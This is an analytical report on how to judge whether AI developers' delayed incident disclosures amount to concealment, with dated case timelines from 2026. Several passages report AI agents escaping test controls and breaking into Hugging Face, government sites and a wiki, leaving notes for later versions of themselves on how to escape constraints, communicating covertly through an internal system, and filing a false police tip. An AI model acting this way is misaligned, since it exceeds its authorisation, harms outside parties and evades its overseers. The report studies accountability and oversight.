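# Whether delayed incident disclosures by AI developers signal concealment

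## What counts as a delay and what counts as concealment

Incident disclosure means an AI developer telling others about an event in which its system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside what the developer authorised. Developers also disclose capability findings, which are results showing that a model can, or may be able to, do something dangerous. Usually, only the company knows about an incident or finding at first. Chris Parker, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz quotes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, compares this to product recalls, in which a manufacturer may find a defect that customers and regulators cannot observe.

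The timing of such disclosures became a public issue in 2026. That July, models that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) was testing got around the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many more disclosures followed, from OpenAI and others, most of them long after the event. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Google learned in July that its models had broken into other companies' systems in May, and kept quiet until the *Wall Street Journal* published the story in September, according to Hashim's *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (2026).

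If a developer reports in September something that happened in June, an outsider can conclude very little from those two dates alone. The company may have learned of the event only the week before. It may have known since June and spent the summer working out what had happened. Or it may have known everything by July and waited for a product launch to pass. The first possibility does occur. OpenAI published four June incidents in October, and it had been unaware of three of them until August or September, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

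### The dates between an incident and its disclosure

Five dates matter. The first is the date of occurrence, which is the day of the system's reported behavior, or the first and last days if the behavior lasted longer. The European Commission's reporting template includes a start date, an end date and a separate date of detection, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

The detection date is the day someone at the developer first knew both that the incident had happened and that the company's own system was responsible. Staff can notice odd traffic without realising that anything has gone wrong, or hear of trouble on a stranger's website without realising that their own agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) caused it. An automated alert does not by itself count as detection either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to one of its monitoring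 tools, explains that a flag means someone should review the agent's actions, and that the tool sometimes flags legitimate activity.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), he alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about agents looking for vulnerabilities inside their test environment. Staff thought the activity was part of the evaluation and let it continue. By his dates, the attack on Hugging Face began twelve days later. Treating June 27 as the detection date would attribute knowledge to the company that, even by the state's account, it did not have. The alert still belongs in the chronology because it bears on the company's competence, but the detection date is the one relevant to its candor.

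The next step is the developer's decision that the matter is reportable. Outsiders seldom learn the date of this decision, though they can sometimes learn the procedure that leads to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places external reporting after triage, investigation and mitigation. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, added a procedure for misalignment, the company's word for models departing from their instructions or intended goals. Any employee may flag a case, and investigators then assess what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for cases that are ready and twelve for those needing a minor investigation, with no fixed time for complex ones. The complex cases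 include those that may require notice to third parties, so the most serious incidents are likely to have no target date.

The last two dates are private notification, when the developer tells an affected party or a regulator but not the public, and public disclosure, when it first publicly identifies the incident. These can happen in either order, and sometimes the victim knows first. Hugging Face, for example, detected and stopped the July intrusion with its own defences.

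A delay can fall between an incident's occurrence, its detection, the decision to report it, private notice to the victim, and publication, and these gaps have different causes. The time between occurrence and detection reflects how well the company monitors its systems. One of OpenAI's models spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26, but the company didn't find out until September, so it wasn't withholding the news in July. The time between detection and the decision to report is, at least in principle, spent on investigation. After that decision, there is less left to find out, so a long wait before telling the victim needs a different explanation. That is why the Australian government complained about an email OpenAI sent on September 10. The email concerned a June intrusion into a health statistics site, and OpenAI had known about the intrusion since August. Between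 private notice and publication, a developer may be waiting for the victim to finish repairs, or may prefer that nobody else finds out.

One of the cases that OpenAI published with its September framework shows how much the length of a delay can depend on whether it is counted from the incident or from its discovery. A model that needed a web source for an answer uploaded a file to the internet and cited it. The earliest example dates from October 2025, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI gives May 25, 2026 as the date of discovery, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. About eleven months passed between the first occurrence and publication, but the company did not know about the behavior for roughly the first seven, so it has to account for the remaining 114 days.

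Two other cases in the same batch were discovered on July 9 and August 9 and disclosed 69 and 38 days later. All three cases were published on the same day despite their different delays, so the launch of the framework, rather than the progress of each investigation, most likely set the publication date.

### Knowledge, withholding and motive

Concealment means knowingly withholding information from an audience in order to avoid that audience's reaction. A developer that doesn't know about an incident has failed to detect it, not concealed it. Nor has a developer concealed an incident if it announced it, even if few people read the announcement.

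The most common and most awkward case is a company that knows something, hasn't told anyone, and has a reason unrelated to how people would react. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes one such reason that OpenAI gave for its earlier record: "we've often waited until we could collate several instances into one report". If that is the whole explanation, the delay isn't concealment. It isn't quite a logistical delay either, which is time spent on detecting, investigating, fixing, notifying or legal duties, because a finished case held for a joint report needs none of those. It would become a strategic delay, which is time added because the developer expects to gain from the audience learning later or never, only if someone favored batching because it kept incidents out of the news. An outsider can accept OpenAI's explanation and still think batching is a bad habit.

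Concealment does not require a bad motive. Timothy Laseter, another of the academics in Buie-Moltz's article, worries that companies will hide vulnerabilities because they fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. Even if a manager were right to expect that from the regulator, hiding the vulnerability would still be concealment.

A late report can also be negligent without being concealed, because negligence is a failure to take proper care and requires neither knowledge nor motive. In its August assessment of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Taken at its word, OpenAI is admitting that it was slow to understand, and one can criticise that severely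 without supposing that anybody hid anything. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* paraphrases the attorney general's office as saying that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape. Ignoring a sign is worse than carelessly missing it, perhaps much worse, but it is still a decision about whether to stop a test, and keeping the public from learning of it would take a separate decision. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem.

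### Four hard cases

A developer that never reads its logs doesn't know about the incidents recorded there, but it may still count as concealing them, depending on why the logs went unread. If the company lacked the staff or the tools, it was negligent. If someone decided against looking because a discovery would have to be reported, the company knew that the logs probably held bad news and acted to avoid the reaction. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and it belongs with concealment. Real cases will often be hard to classify. OpenAI says that it has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic (its models' activity in one common form of training and in testing), which implies that some of this traffic previously went unmonitored. Either negligence or wilful blindness could explain that gap, but the company later searched its old records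 and published what it found, which counts somewhat against wilful blindness.

A second developer tells a regulator but not the public. It has concealed nothing from the regulator. It knew about the incident and withheld it from the public, so only its motive is in doubt. That motive may be innocent, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies report to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A company can therefore meet its obligations without telling the public. Outsiders may not be able to check whether it has met them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki, but would not say when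 the report arrived.

The third files the event under a category that it does not publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation for its silence over the wiki: "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question". OpenAI put research findings in occasional papers and the documents that accompany new models, while it announced security breaches promptly. The Next Web considers the distinction real and observes that the European code has no clear place for such an event either. One useful test is whether the category existed before the incident. If it did, and the company applies it to flattering and embarrassing results alike, it is a reason for silence that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. A label chosen after seeing the event is much more suspicious.

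But even an old and consistent category can be a bad one. *Deviant Machines* (2026), by the Georgetown scholars Lemieux and Abouzeid, objects that "misalignment" is the developer's own word and keeps attention on the developer rather than on the affected platforms and victims. The owner of a defaced website, for example, is unlikely to see the incident as a research question.

The fourth developer discloses the event but omits its cause. This is normal in a first report, because the cause may still be unknown. The European Commission's template asks only for the likely cause at first and leaves the definitive one to the final report. If the developer knows the cause by the final report and omits it because it is embarrassing, the developer has concealed the cause even though it disclosed the incident.

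These cases are difficult mainly because the answer to "did they conceal it?" depends on what information the company withheld, from whom, and for how long. A company can be open with its regulator but evasive with its customers, or report an event promptly without disclosing the damage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Its coding accounts for this by separating firms that had disclosed no AI harms from firms that had disclosed some, but not the type of risk that then materialised.

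Large totals also need careful interpretation. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had made 27 of the cases public. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had withheld at least 53 cases from the public. The totals don't establish why, or whether the people affected had already been told privately. OpenAI says it has notified affected organisations.

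### Delay as a signal

Motive is the part of the definition that nobody outside the company can observe, so outsiders have to infer it from what they can see. Economists call such evidence a signal. In the strict sense, a signal is an action by someone who knows more than the audience does, where the action is easier or more attractive for some types of person than for others. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, an employer can't see ability but can see a degree, which is informative because able people find it easier to earn one. In a looser sense, a signal is anything observable whose probability depends on the hidden fact. A delay is a signal in this looser sense, since the developer chooses part of it and the investigation imposes the rest.

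How far a signal should move an observer's opinion is a matter for Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability the observer gives to concealment before considering the evidence, and the prior odds are that probability expressed as odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under strategic delay than under logistical delay. The posterior odds are the odds the observer should give to concealment after considering the evidence.

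As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a company deliberately holds back 20% of its incident reports. Suppose also that 60% of held-back reports appear more than 60 days after detection, compared with 30% of honestly handled ones. Out of 100 reports, 12 of the 20 held-back ones and 24 of the 80 honest ones would be that late. If a new report appears after more than 60 days, the probability that it was held back is therefore 12 in 36, or one in three. The delay doubles the odds of concealment from 1:4 to 1:2, but an innocent explanation is still twice as likely.

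Now suppose that the observer knows only the date of the incident, and that the report came more than 90 days later. If developers often discover incidents late, most reports will take that long whatever the company's intentions, say 66% of those deliberately held back and 60% of the others. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, and the probability of concealment rises only from 20% to just under 22%. Although this delay is longer than 60 days, it is hardly evidence of concealment, because it is measured from the incident rather than from when the company learned of it.

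A delay is evidence of concealment only to the extent that it is more likely when a company is hiding something than when it isn't. Assessing a delay therefore requires estimating how often a company with nothing to hide would have waited just as long.

Real percentages are hard to obtain, especially the prior. It can't be estimated from published incidents because, as Lemieux and Abouzeid caution, disclosure determines which incidents enter the record. An incident that a developer has successfully concealed has no publication date, so its delay can't be measured.

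## Dating each step from incident to disclosure

Once an incident is public, an observer can usually recover most of its dates from press reports, company posts and official papers. The observer then lists each dated event, notes who supplied the date, divides the total delay into the intervals between events, and asks which intervals the developer controlled.

Besides the developer's own actions, the list should include the victim's discovery of the damage and any meeting at which the company could have raised the matter. If the company told several parties, each needs its own entry, since they may have heard on different days. All the dates should use one time zone. By mid-morning in California it is the next day in Sydney, so an American and an Australian newspaper can correctly give different dates for the same event.

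Recording who supplied a date is useful because five articles with the same date may all have copied it from one company statement. The victim can say when the attack happened and when the warning arrived, but usually only the developer can say when its staff found out about the attack.

After learning of an incident, a developer has almost complete control over when it tells the victim. It has less control over when the public hears, because a victim who knows about the incident also has a say.

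### The Australian Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figures and got into parts of the site that were not public. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

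The most detailed dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them day by day. The model gained access between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, eastern Australian time, which was still June 18 in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on September 10, 83 days after the model gained access and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew.

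Tom's Hardware's headline *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email, which adds a day. The extra day is harmless, but the wording is misleading because readers will naturally take it to mean that OpenAI knew about the breach for 84 days.

The 29-day figure emerged gradually. When the story broke, OpenAI said only that it had learned of the breach in August, so the delay could have been anywhere from 10 to 40 days. It then said mid-August, and the tabled papers later ruled out the shorter delays. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* dates the discovery to mid-August in one passage and July in another. July is probably a mistake, since OpenAI began reviewing its old training and testing runs after the Hugging Face attack in July and didn't reach this case until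 August.

The 54 days reflect the monitoring OpenAI had in June. Nobody at the company noticed the intrusion as it happened, and staff found it only by going back through what Information Age describes as billions of runs. OpenAI says its current systems would have caught the activity and urgently called in a person.

The 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave the same explanation to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information".

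OpenAI may well have spent some of the time investigating. The email reported no evidence that the model had read patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in, and checking for those things takes longer than establishing that something happened. But Services Australia didn't need the full account to secure the portal. The portal stayed online until the evening of September 15, at least 34 days after OpenAI knew that a model had broken into it.

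Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1, and Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president for global policy, met senior officials on September 14. Neither appears to have brought up the breach, according to Hashim. The first meeting took place at least 20 days after OpenAI knew, so the company had someone in government it could have told. But nobody has established that Altman himself knew, so the meeting doesn't show that he concealed the breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the committee staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. By that account, the security team knew and the executives may not have. The email had reached the agency's inbox four days before the second meeting, so if O'Leary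 knew and didn't mention the breach, she was withholding less than Altman would have been.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that staff checked it once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, they confirmed the flaw on September 15, rated the incident's impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on September 19, nine days after the email.

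OpenAI bears some responsibility for those nine days, since it chose which inbox to email. The email began by announcing a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and signed off with "Best". Services Australia started by checking whether the vulnerability existed, as an agency would after receiving a message like that. But after September 10, OpenAI no longer controlled how quickly the news spread through the government.

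A cabinet member dated the first "technical exchange" with OpenAI to September 22, but the tabled papers show that the company had not been unreachable for the twelve days before then. Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's local team on September 16, and Services Australia held several discussions with the company on September 19. September 22 was the day of a scheduled call with the security team in San Francisco.

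Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on September 23 (September 24 in Australia), 14 days after the email. OpenAI had published nothing about it by then, and had left it out of the six cases released with its new reporting framework on September 16. These 14 days are much weaker evidence of concealment than the 29 days before them. Until September 15, an announcement would have drawn attention to a security hole that was still open. On September 18, the breached agency's chief information security officer told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, so the agency itself wanted the matter kept quiet for the time being, whether or not OpenAI agreed.

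OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated September 28, and Kwon apologised again in person. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. That is evidence that OpenAI meant to tell Services Australia, but it doesn't explain why the company took so long. According to KBC, Kwon added that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours. Faster detection would not by itself have shortened the 29 days, which began only once OpenAI knew of the breach. Kwon also described a change more relevant to that delay, which is that OpenAI now notifies the affected party even before it fully understands what happened.

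### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems without help, so the case has dates that don't depend on OpenAI. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, told Reuters that the intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13 (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, The Straits Times). On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, without naming whose it was. Over the weekend of July 18 and 19, according to two unnamed sources, OpenAI staff found clues in their logs that an agent had escaped its test environment. The two companies first discussed the incident on or around July 20. On July 21 OpenAI published a statement that called its findings preliminary (*OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw*, Geo News, 2026).

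The detection date is July 20 or very close to it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. By that account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack. Until that conversation, OpenAI knew that its agents had got out, but not where they had been. If we count from the weekend's discovery in the logs instead, the public statement still came only two or three days later.

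The ten days in James's (2026) title, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, match the gap between July 11 and July 21, but OpenAI had nothing to tell for about nine of them because it didn't know. Smalley and Greig write that the company "waited" until five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm the incident. The five-day count is right, but "waited" implies that OpenAI already knew on July 16, and Reuters' sources say it realised only later.

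OpenAI deserves limited credit for its quick statement. Hugging Face had already gone public and called the FBI, so a long silence would have been risky as well as wrong. The nine days before the statement reflect badly on OpenAI's monitoring. Hugging Face, with no access to OpenAI's logs, had detected and contained the attack before OpenAI noticed it. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, so fast that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

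Reuters also reported earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether either was linked to the July attack. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them.

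The objection is too general to correct any particular date. The main chronology still holds because it relies on Wolf, who spoke on the record, and on two public announcements. The evidence for the warning signs is less secure because it comes from unnamed sources, but a technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August gives it some support. The report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, through an internal system for storing software, and then compromising that system and causing an outage in early July.

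According to Willison's chronology, the outage happened on July 4, and OpenAI responded by revoking the compromised credentials and deleting the agents' messages. So staff knew in early July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents had misused an internal system. The internal compromise is best treated as a separate incident with its own detection date, because a combined timeline would make it look as if OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack before it happened. The earlier incident still gave the company reason to watch its agents more closely.

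### Anthropic's breaches and the Philadelphia tip

On July 30, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The breaches dated back to April. The company found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which does not give the day of the discovery.

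The date of discovery can still be narrowed down. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes at length from a later report in which Anthropic explains that it began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity evaluations. If that review found the breaches, Anthropic learned of them between July 1 and July 30 and waited at most 29 days to disclose them. The delay was probably shorter. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that Anthropic had reviewed transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. If he meant the same review, and if it began only after OpenAI's statement of July 21, Anthropic waited at most nine days. The earliest breach, by contrast, had gone unnoticed for two to four months.

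Anthropic's second case has exact dates. On the night of July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene. The site marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives the police department's account of what followed. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, notified the department on October 7 and met its representatives the next day. The police issued a press release on the morning of October 9, and Anthropic published its own report that day.

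The tip therefore went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic took nine more days to tell the police, and the public learned of it two days later. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, which combines two failings of very different size, the long delay in detection and the much shorter one in reporting.

Several news reports give September 28 as the discovery date, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the White House also said Anthropic had discovered various incidents in late September. These accounts are weak corroboration because the police were repeating what Anthropic had told them, and the White House was describing a disclosure Anthropic had made to it. The notification date is firmer because the police know when they were told.

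A much older incident became public at the same time. One of Anthropic's models submitted 19 applications for US visas through the State Department's live website in August 2025, and another in May 2026. These figures come from the State Department because Anthropic's public report did not name the agency, as PJ Media notes. A department spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* that the department didn't process the applications because all were incomplete. Anthropic told officials on October 8, about fourteen months after the first batch. If the applications were among the incidents that the White House dated to late September, Anthropic had known about them for less than three weeks when it told officials.

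Anthropic influenced these detection dates by choosing where to look first. It reviewed the cybersecurity tests, in which models deliberately attack practice targets, before milder cases such as unwanted form submissions. That order was sensible, but it delayed detection of the visa applications and the police tip until the autumn.

### Slow detection and slow reporting

The table gives the intervals in days. The Medicare intervals use Australian dates, and the Hugging Face intervals count from the first day of the intrusion.

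| Incident | Before detection | Detection to private notice | Private notice to publication | Total | Origin of the detection date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | At most 54 | At least 29 | 14 | 97 | OpenAI's internal record, as given in papers tabled in parliament |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | About 9 | Same day | About 1 | 10 | OpenAI's conference talk, broadly consistent with Reuters' sources |
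| Three organisations (Anthropic) | 62 to 120 | 0 to 29, up to publication | Counted at left | 91 to 120 | Anthropic's statement that its review began in July |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 72 | 9 | 2 | 83 | Anthropic, through the police |

OpenAI notified Services Australia 83 days after the intrusion, and Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police 81 days after the false tip. Although the totals are similar, OpenAI waited at least 29 days after learning of the incident, while Anthropic waited nine. The Anthropic breaches announced in July could have the longest total delay in the table, but Anthropic may have disclosed them almost as soon as it learned of them.

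A long time before detection points to weak monitoring, and it raises questions about honesty only if someone chose not to look. Weak monitoring is still a serious failing because harm can grow unnoticed. Anthropic shut down the automated testing process behind the Philadelphia tip only after discovering the tip in September, and the process could have sent more false forms to other websites before then. The remedy is better logging, alerts that reach a person, and restrictions on what models can do online during tests. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access across all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

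A long silence after detection raises the question of motive, because the developer knows something the victim doesn't and could tell them with a phone call. But the silence alone doesn't settle that question. The 29 days in the Medicare case could have gone on investigation, confusion inside the company about whom to tell, or hoping the matter would stay small. A developer should still have to explain this delay, because late detection can't account for time that passed after detection.

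Treating the time before and after a company discovers an incident as a single delay can mislead in either direction. Critics can present months when the company didn't know about the incident as months of secrecy. The company can respond to a complaint about the weeks after discovery by explaining how hard it is to find one bad run among billions. OpenAI's apology for the Medicare breach mostly avoids this, since the company separately admits that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

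### When the detection date is missing or comes only from the developer

If the developer gives no detection date, an observer can often work out the earliest and latest days it could have learned of the incident. A reasonable earliest date is the start of the review that found the incident, provided nobody had noticed it before. The latest is the day the company first showed that it knew, such as by emailing the victim. The observer then calculates the length of the silence from each date and checks whether the conclusion changes. For the three breaches that Anthropic announced in July, the silence lasted between 0 and 29 days. The upper figure equals the minimum in the Medicare case, so the dates alone can't show whether Anthropic was quicker than OpenAI.

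Outsiders sometimes know when a developer learned of an incident. Irregular, a security startup, ran the tests in which models from Google and Meta broke into other companies' systems, so it may know when each developer first heard of the problem. It also told the Associated Press that Meta's incident, disclosed on August 5, involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed on July 30. Meta therefore had at least a public reason to check its own tests from that date.

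Warnings from researchers can also supply a date. Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, told the Canadian government on September 28 about apparent hacking attempts on the national archives' website in May and June. It could not confidently link them to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings. If OpenAI later confirms that its agents were responsible, it will have known of the matter before that day. The time between the warning and the confirmation would count as investigation, and an observer could ask whether the investigation took longer than necessary.

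Direct questions are useful for the same reason. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). The refusal doesn't reveal what OpenAI knew, but if it turns out that the company had detected another such incident before the date of the letter, then it stayed silent about that incident after being asked.

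More often there is a detection date, but the developer is its only source. A company that wants to look candid has a reason to give a late date, because that makes more of the delay look like slow detection rather than secrecy. This incentive is limited, since a later date also makes the company's monitoring look worse. Dates that hurt the company's case for candor deserve more trust. OpenAI gained nothing by saying it had known about the Medicare breach since mid-August, so an observer can safely accept that it knew by then, though it may have known sooner.

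An observer can also ask how wrong a reported discovery date would have to be to change the assessment. Anthropic would have kept the Philadelphia police waiting as long as OpenAI kept Services Australia only if it had discovered the false tip by September 8. It would then have misstated the date by 20 days to the police and, in effect, to the White House. That is possible, but it is a much more serious accusation than saying that a company rounded a date in its own favour. In the Hugging Face case, moving detection back by two days barely changes the assessment.

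Official documents help establish a date only if the date comes from an independent source. The Australian documents are good evidence of when the email arrived and who read it, but their August 12 date still comes from OpenAI, because no Australian official could see the company's internal records. A time-stamped entry from those records, such as the first message in which an employee connected the model to the portal, would be much better evidence than a date in a later statement.

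## How long a delay can last without concealment

After finding an incident, a developer may need weeks to prepare a reliable account. The company may be searching its records, working out whose system was responsible, waiting for a repair, contacting the people affected, following police instructions or consulting lawyers. These tasks take very different amounts of time, and some leave much better evidence than others.

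### Searching months of agent logs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing about 50 petabytes of records of what its models had done during training and testing. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates a person would need 66 million years to read that much plain text. AI systems go through the records three times, using nearly 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. People then examine each remaining case. OpenAI expects the review to take months.

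Early impressions from a search like this can be wrong. Calcalist reported that around the end of July, a source told Reuters that the additional cases found so far were limited in scope and that no agent seemed to have left OpenAI's own network. About two weeks later, staff found the intrusions into Australian government websites. By mid-September OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents, by one person's estimate in Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz's (2026) *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, and the number was still rising. In mid-October the company published four more cases from June, bringing its public list to 19.

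Slow discovery is a real cause of delay, and outsiders can partly check whether it explains a particular case. OpenAI says it is working through its records month by month, so incidents from the same month should generally be discovered around the same time. The June incidents loosely fit this pattern, since most were discovered in August and September. If a company's discovery dates clustered just before journalists published their stories, slow discovery would be a less convincing explanation for the delay.

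A long search can justify a delay only for incidents the company hasn't found yet. If OpenAI's leadership had known about the German wiki for weeks, as Reuters reported and The Next Web relayed, a search can't explain the company's silence about it.

The size of the logs is also a weaker excuse for delay when an incident left traces on the public internet. Seetharaman and colleagues report that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, uncovered many of the incidents. A small group of investigators found the wiki without access to OpenAI's records. Both they and OpenAI could start from the pages the agents had altered.

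A developer that notices an incident early can disclose it quickly. By October 16, OpenAI's list included an incident from October 6, in which a model it uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, according to Forlini. Detection, investigation and publication together took at most ten days. OpenAI discovered the cryptocurrency payment in September and added it to the same list roughly two to six weeks later.

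### Tracing the agent, repairing the flaw and telling the victim

Attribution means connecting the damage to a particular system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says investigators may need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The developer holds most of this, so a developer that keeps good records can make the connection much faster than the victim. Hugging Face could describe the July attack but, as The Record reports, did not know who was responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19 and connected its agents to the attack the next day.

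Attribution takes longer when the relevant knowledge is spread across a company. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. OpenAI's August account says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or how much communication between agents mattered. Such a delay is plausible in a large organisation, though it reflects poorly on the company. Internal messages and incident tickets would show how the knowledge spread, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

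Developers have good reason to withhold details of a security flaw that others could still exploit, but an unfinished repair is usually a poor reason to withhold the fact that an incident happened. In its first notice about the Hugging Face incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and that it had told the software's maker and was working with it on a patch. OpenAI named the product, a package manager called Artifactory, a week later and published its full technical report on August 26. It therefore announced the incident before the patch was ready, though the need for a patch may have delayed some details for weeks.

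How long a repair takes depends on who has to make it. OpenAI rebuilt its own copy of Artifactory by July 8, three days after opening a security incident. Services Australia protected its portal by taking it offline on the day it confirmed the flaw. A software maker may need weeks or months, because it has to write and test a patch that works for all its customers. Patches usually have public release dates, so an observer can check whether a developer disclosed the incident once the repair was finished.

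Notifying the affected parties takes longer as their number grows. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26. It sends a notice when a model bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, or when it is unsure whether the data was meant to be public. A notice therefore doesn't establish that a break-in occurred. For example, OpenAI said it had found no access to accounts or non-public information at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

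For each organisation, the developer has to establish what the model touched, find the right contact and answer questions, but it can notify some organisations before it has finished this work for the others. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI sends notices on a rolling basis. The review found the activity in mid-August, but OpenAI notified the four affected Australian agencies between September 10 and 24, so the last of them waited almost six weeks. OpenAI was contacting dozens of other organisations in the same period, which may explain some of the wait, but sending four agencies a short warning is not much work.

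The emails themselves are unusually good evidence, because the recipients have dated copies that the developer can't alter.

Victims who know about an incident may want time before the public learns of it. Several organisations asked OpenAI for confidentiality, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article drawing on the BBC. OpenAI says it lets each organisation decide whether and when to publish, since some may find a flaw they want to repair. That justifies withholding the organisation's name for a while, but the developer can still describe the event without naming the organisation, as OpenAI did in October with a government website from which a model had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

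Most of the work of investigating an incident, arranging repairs and preparing notices can go on at the same time. A company that takes two weeks for each in turn needs six weeks largely because it didn't overlap them. Judging by the cases so far, a developer that has identified its own agent's activity can usually warn the victim within days, even if a public account takes several weeks.

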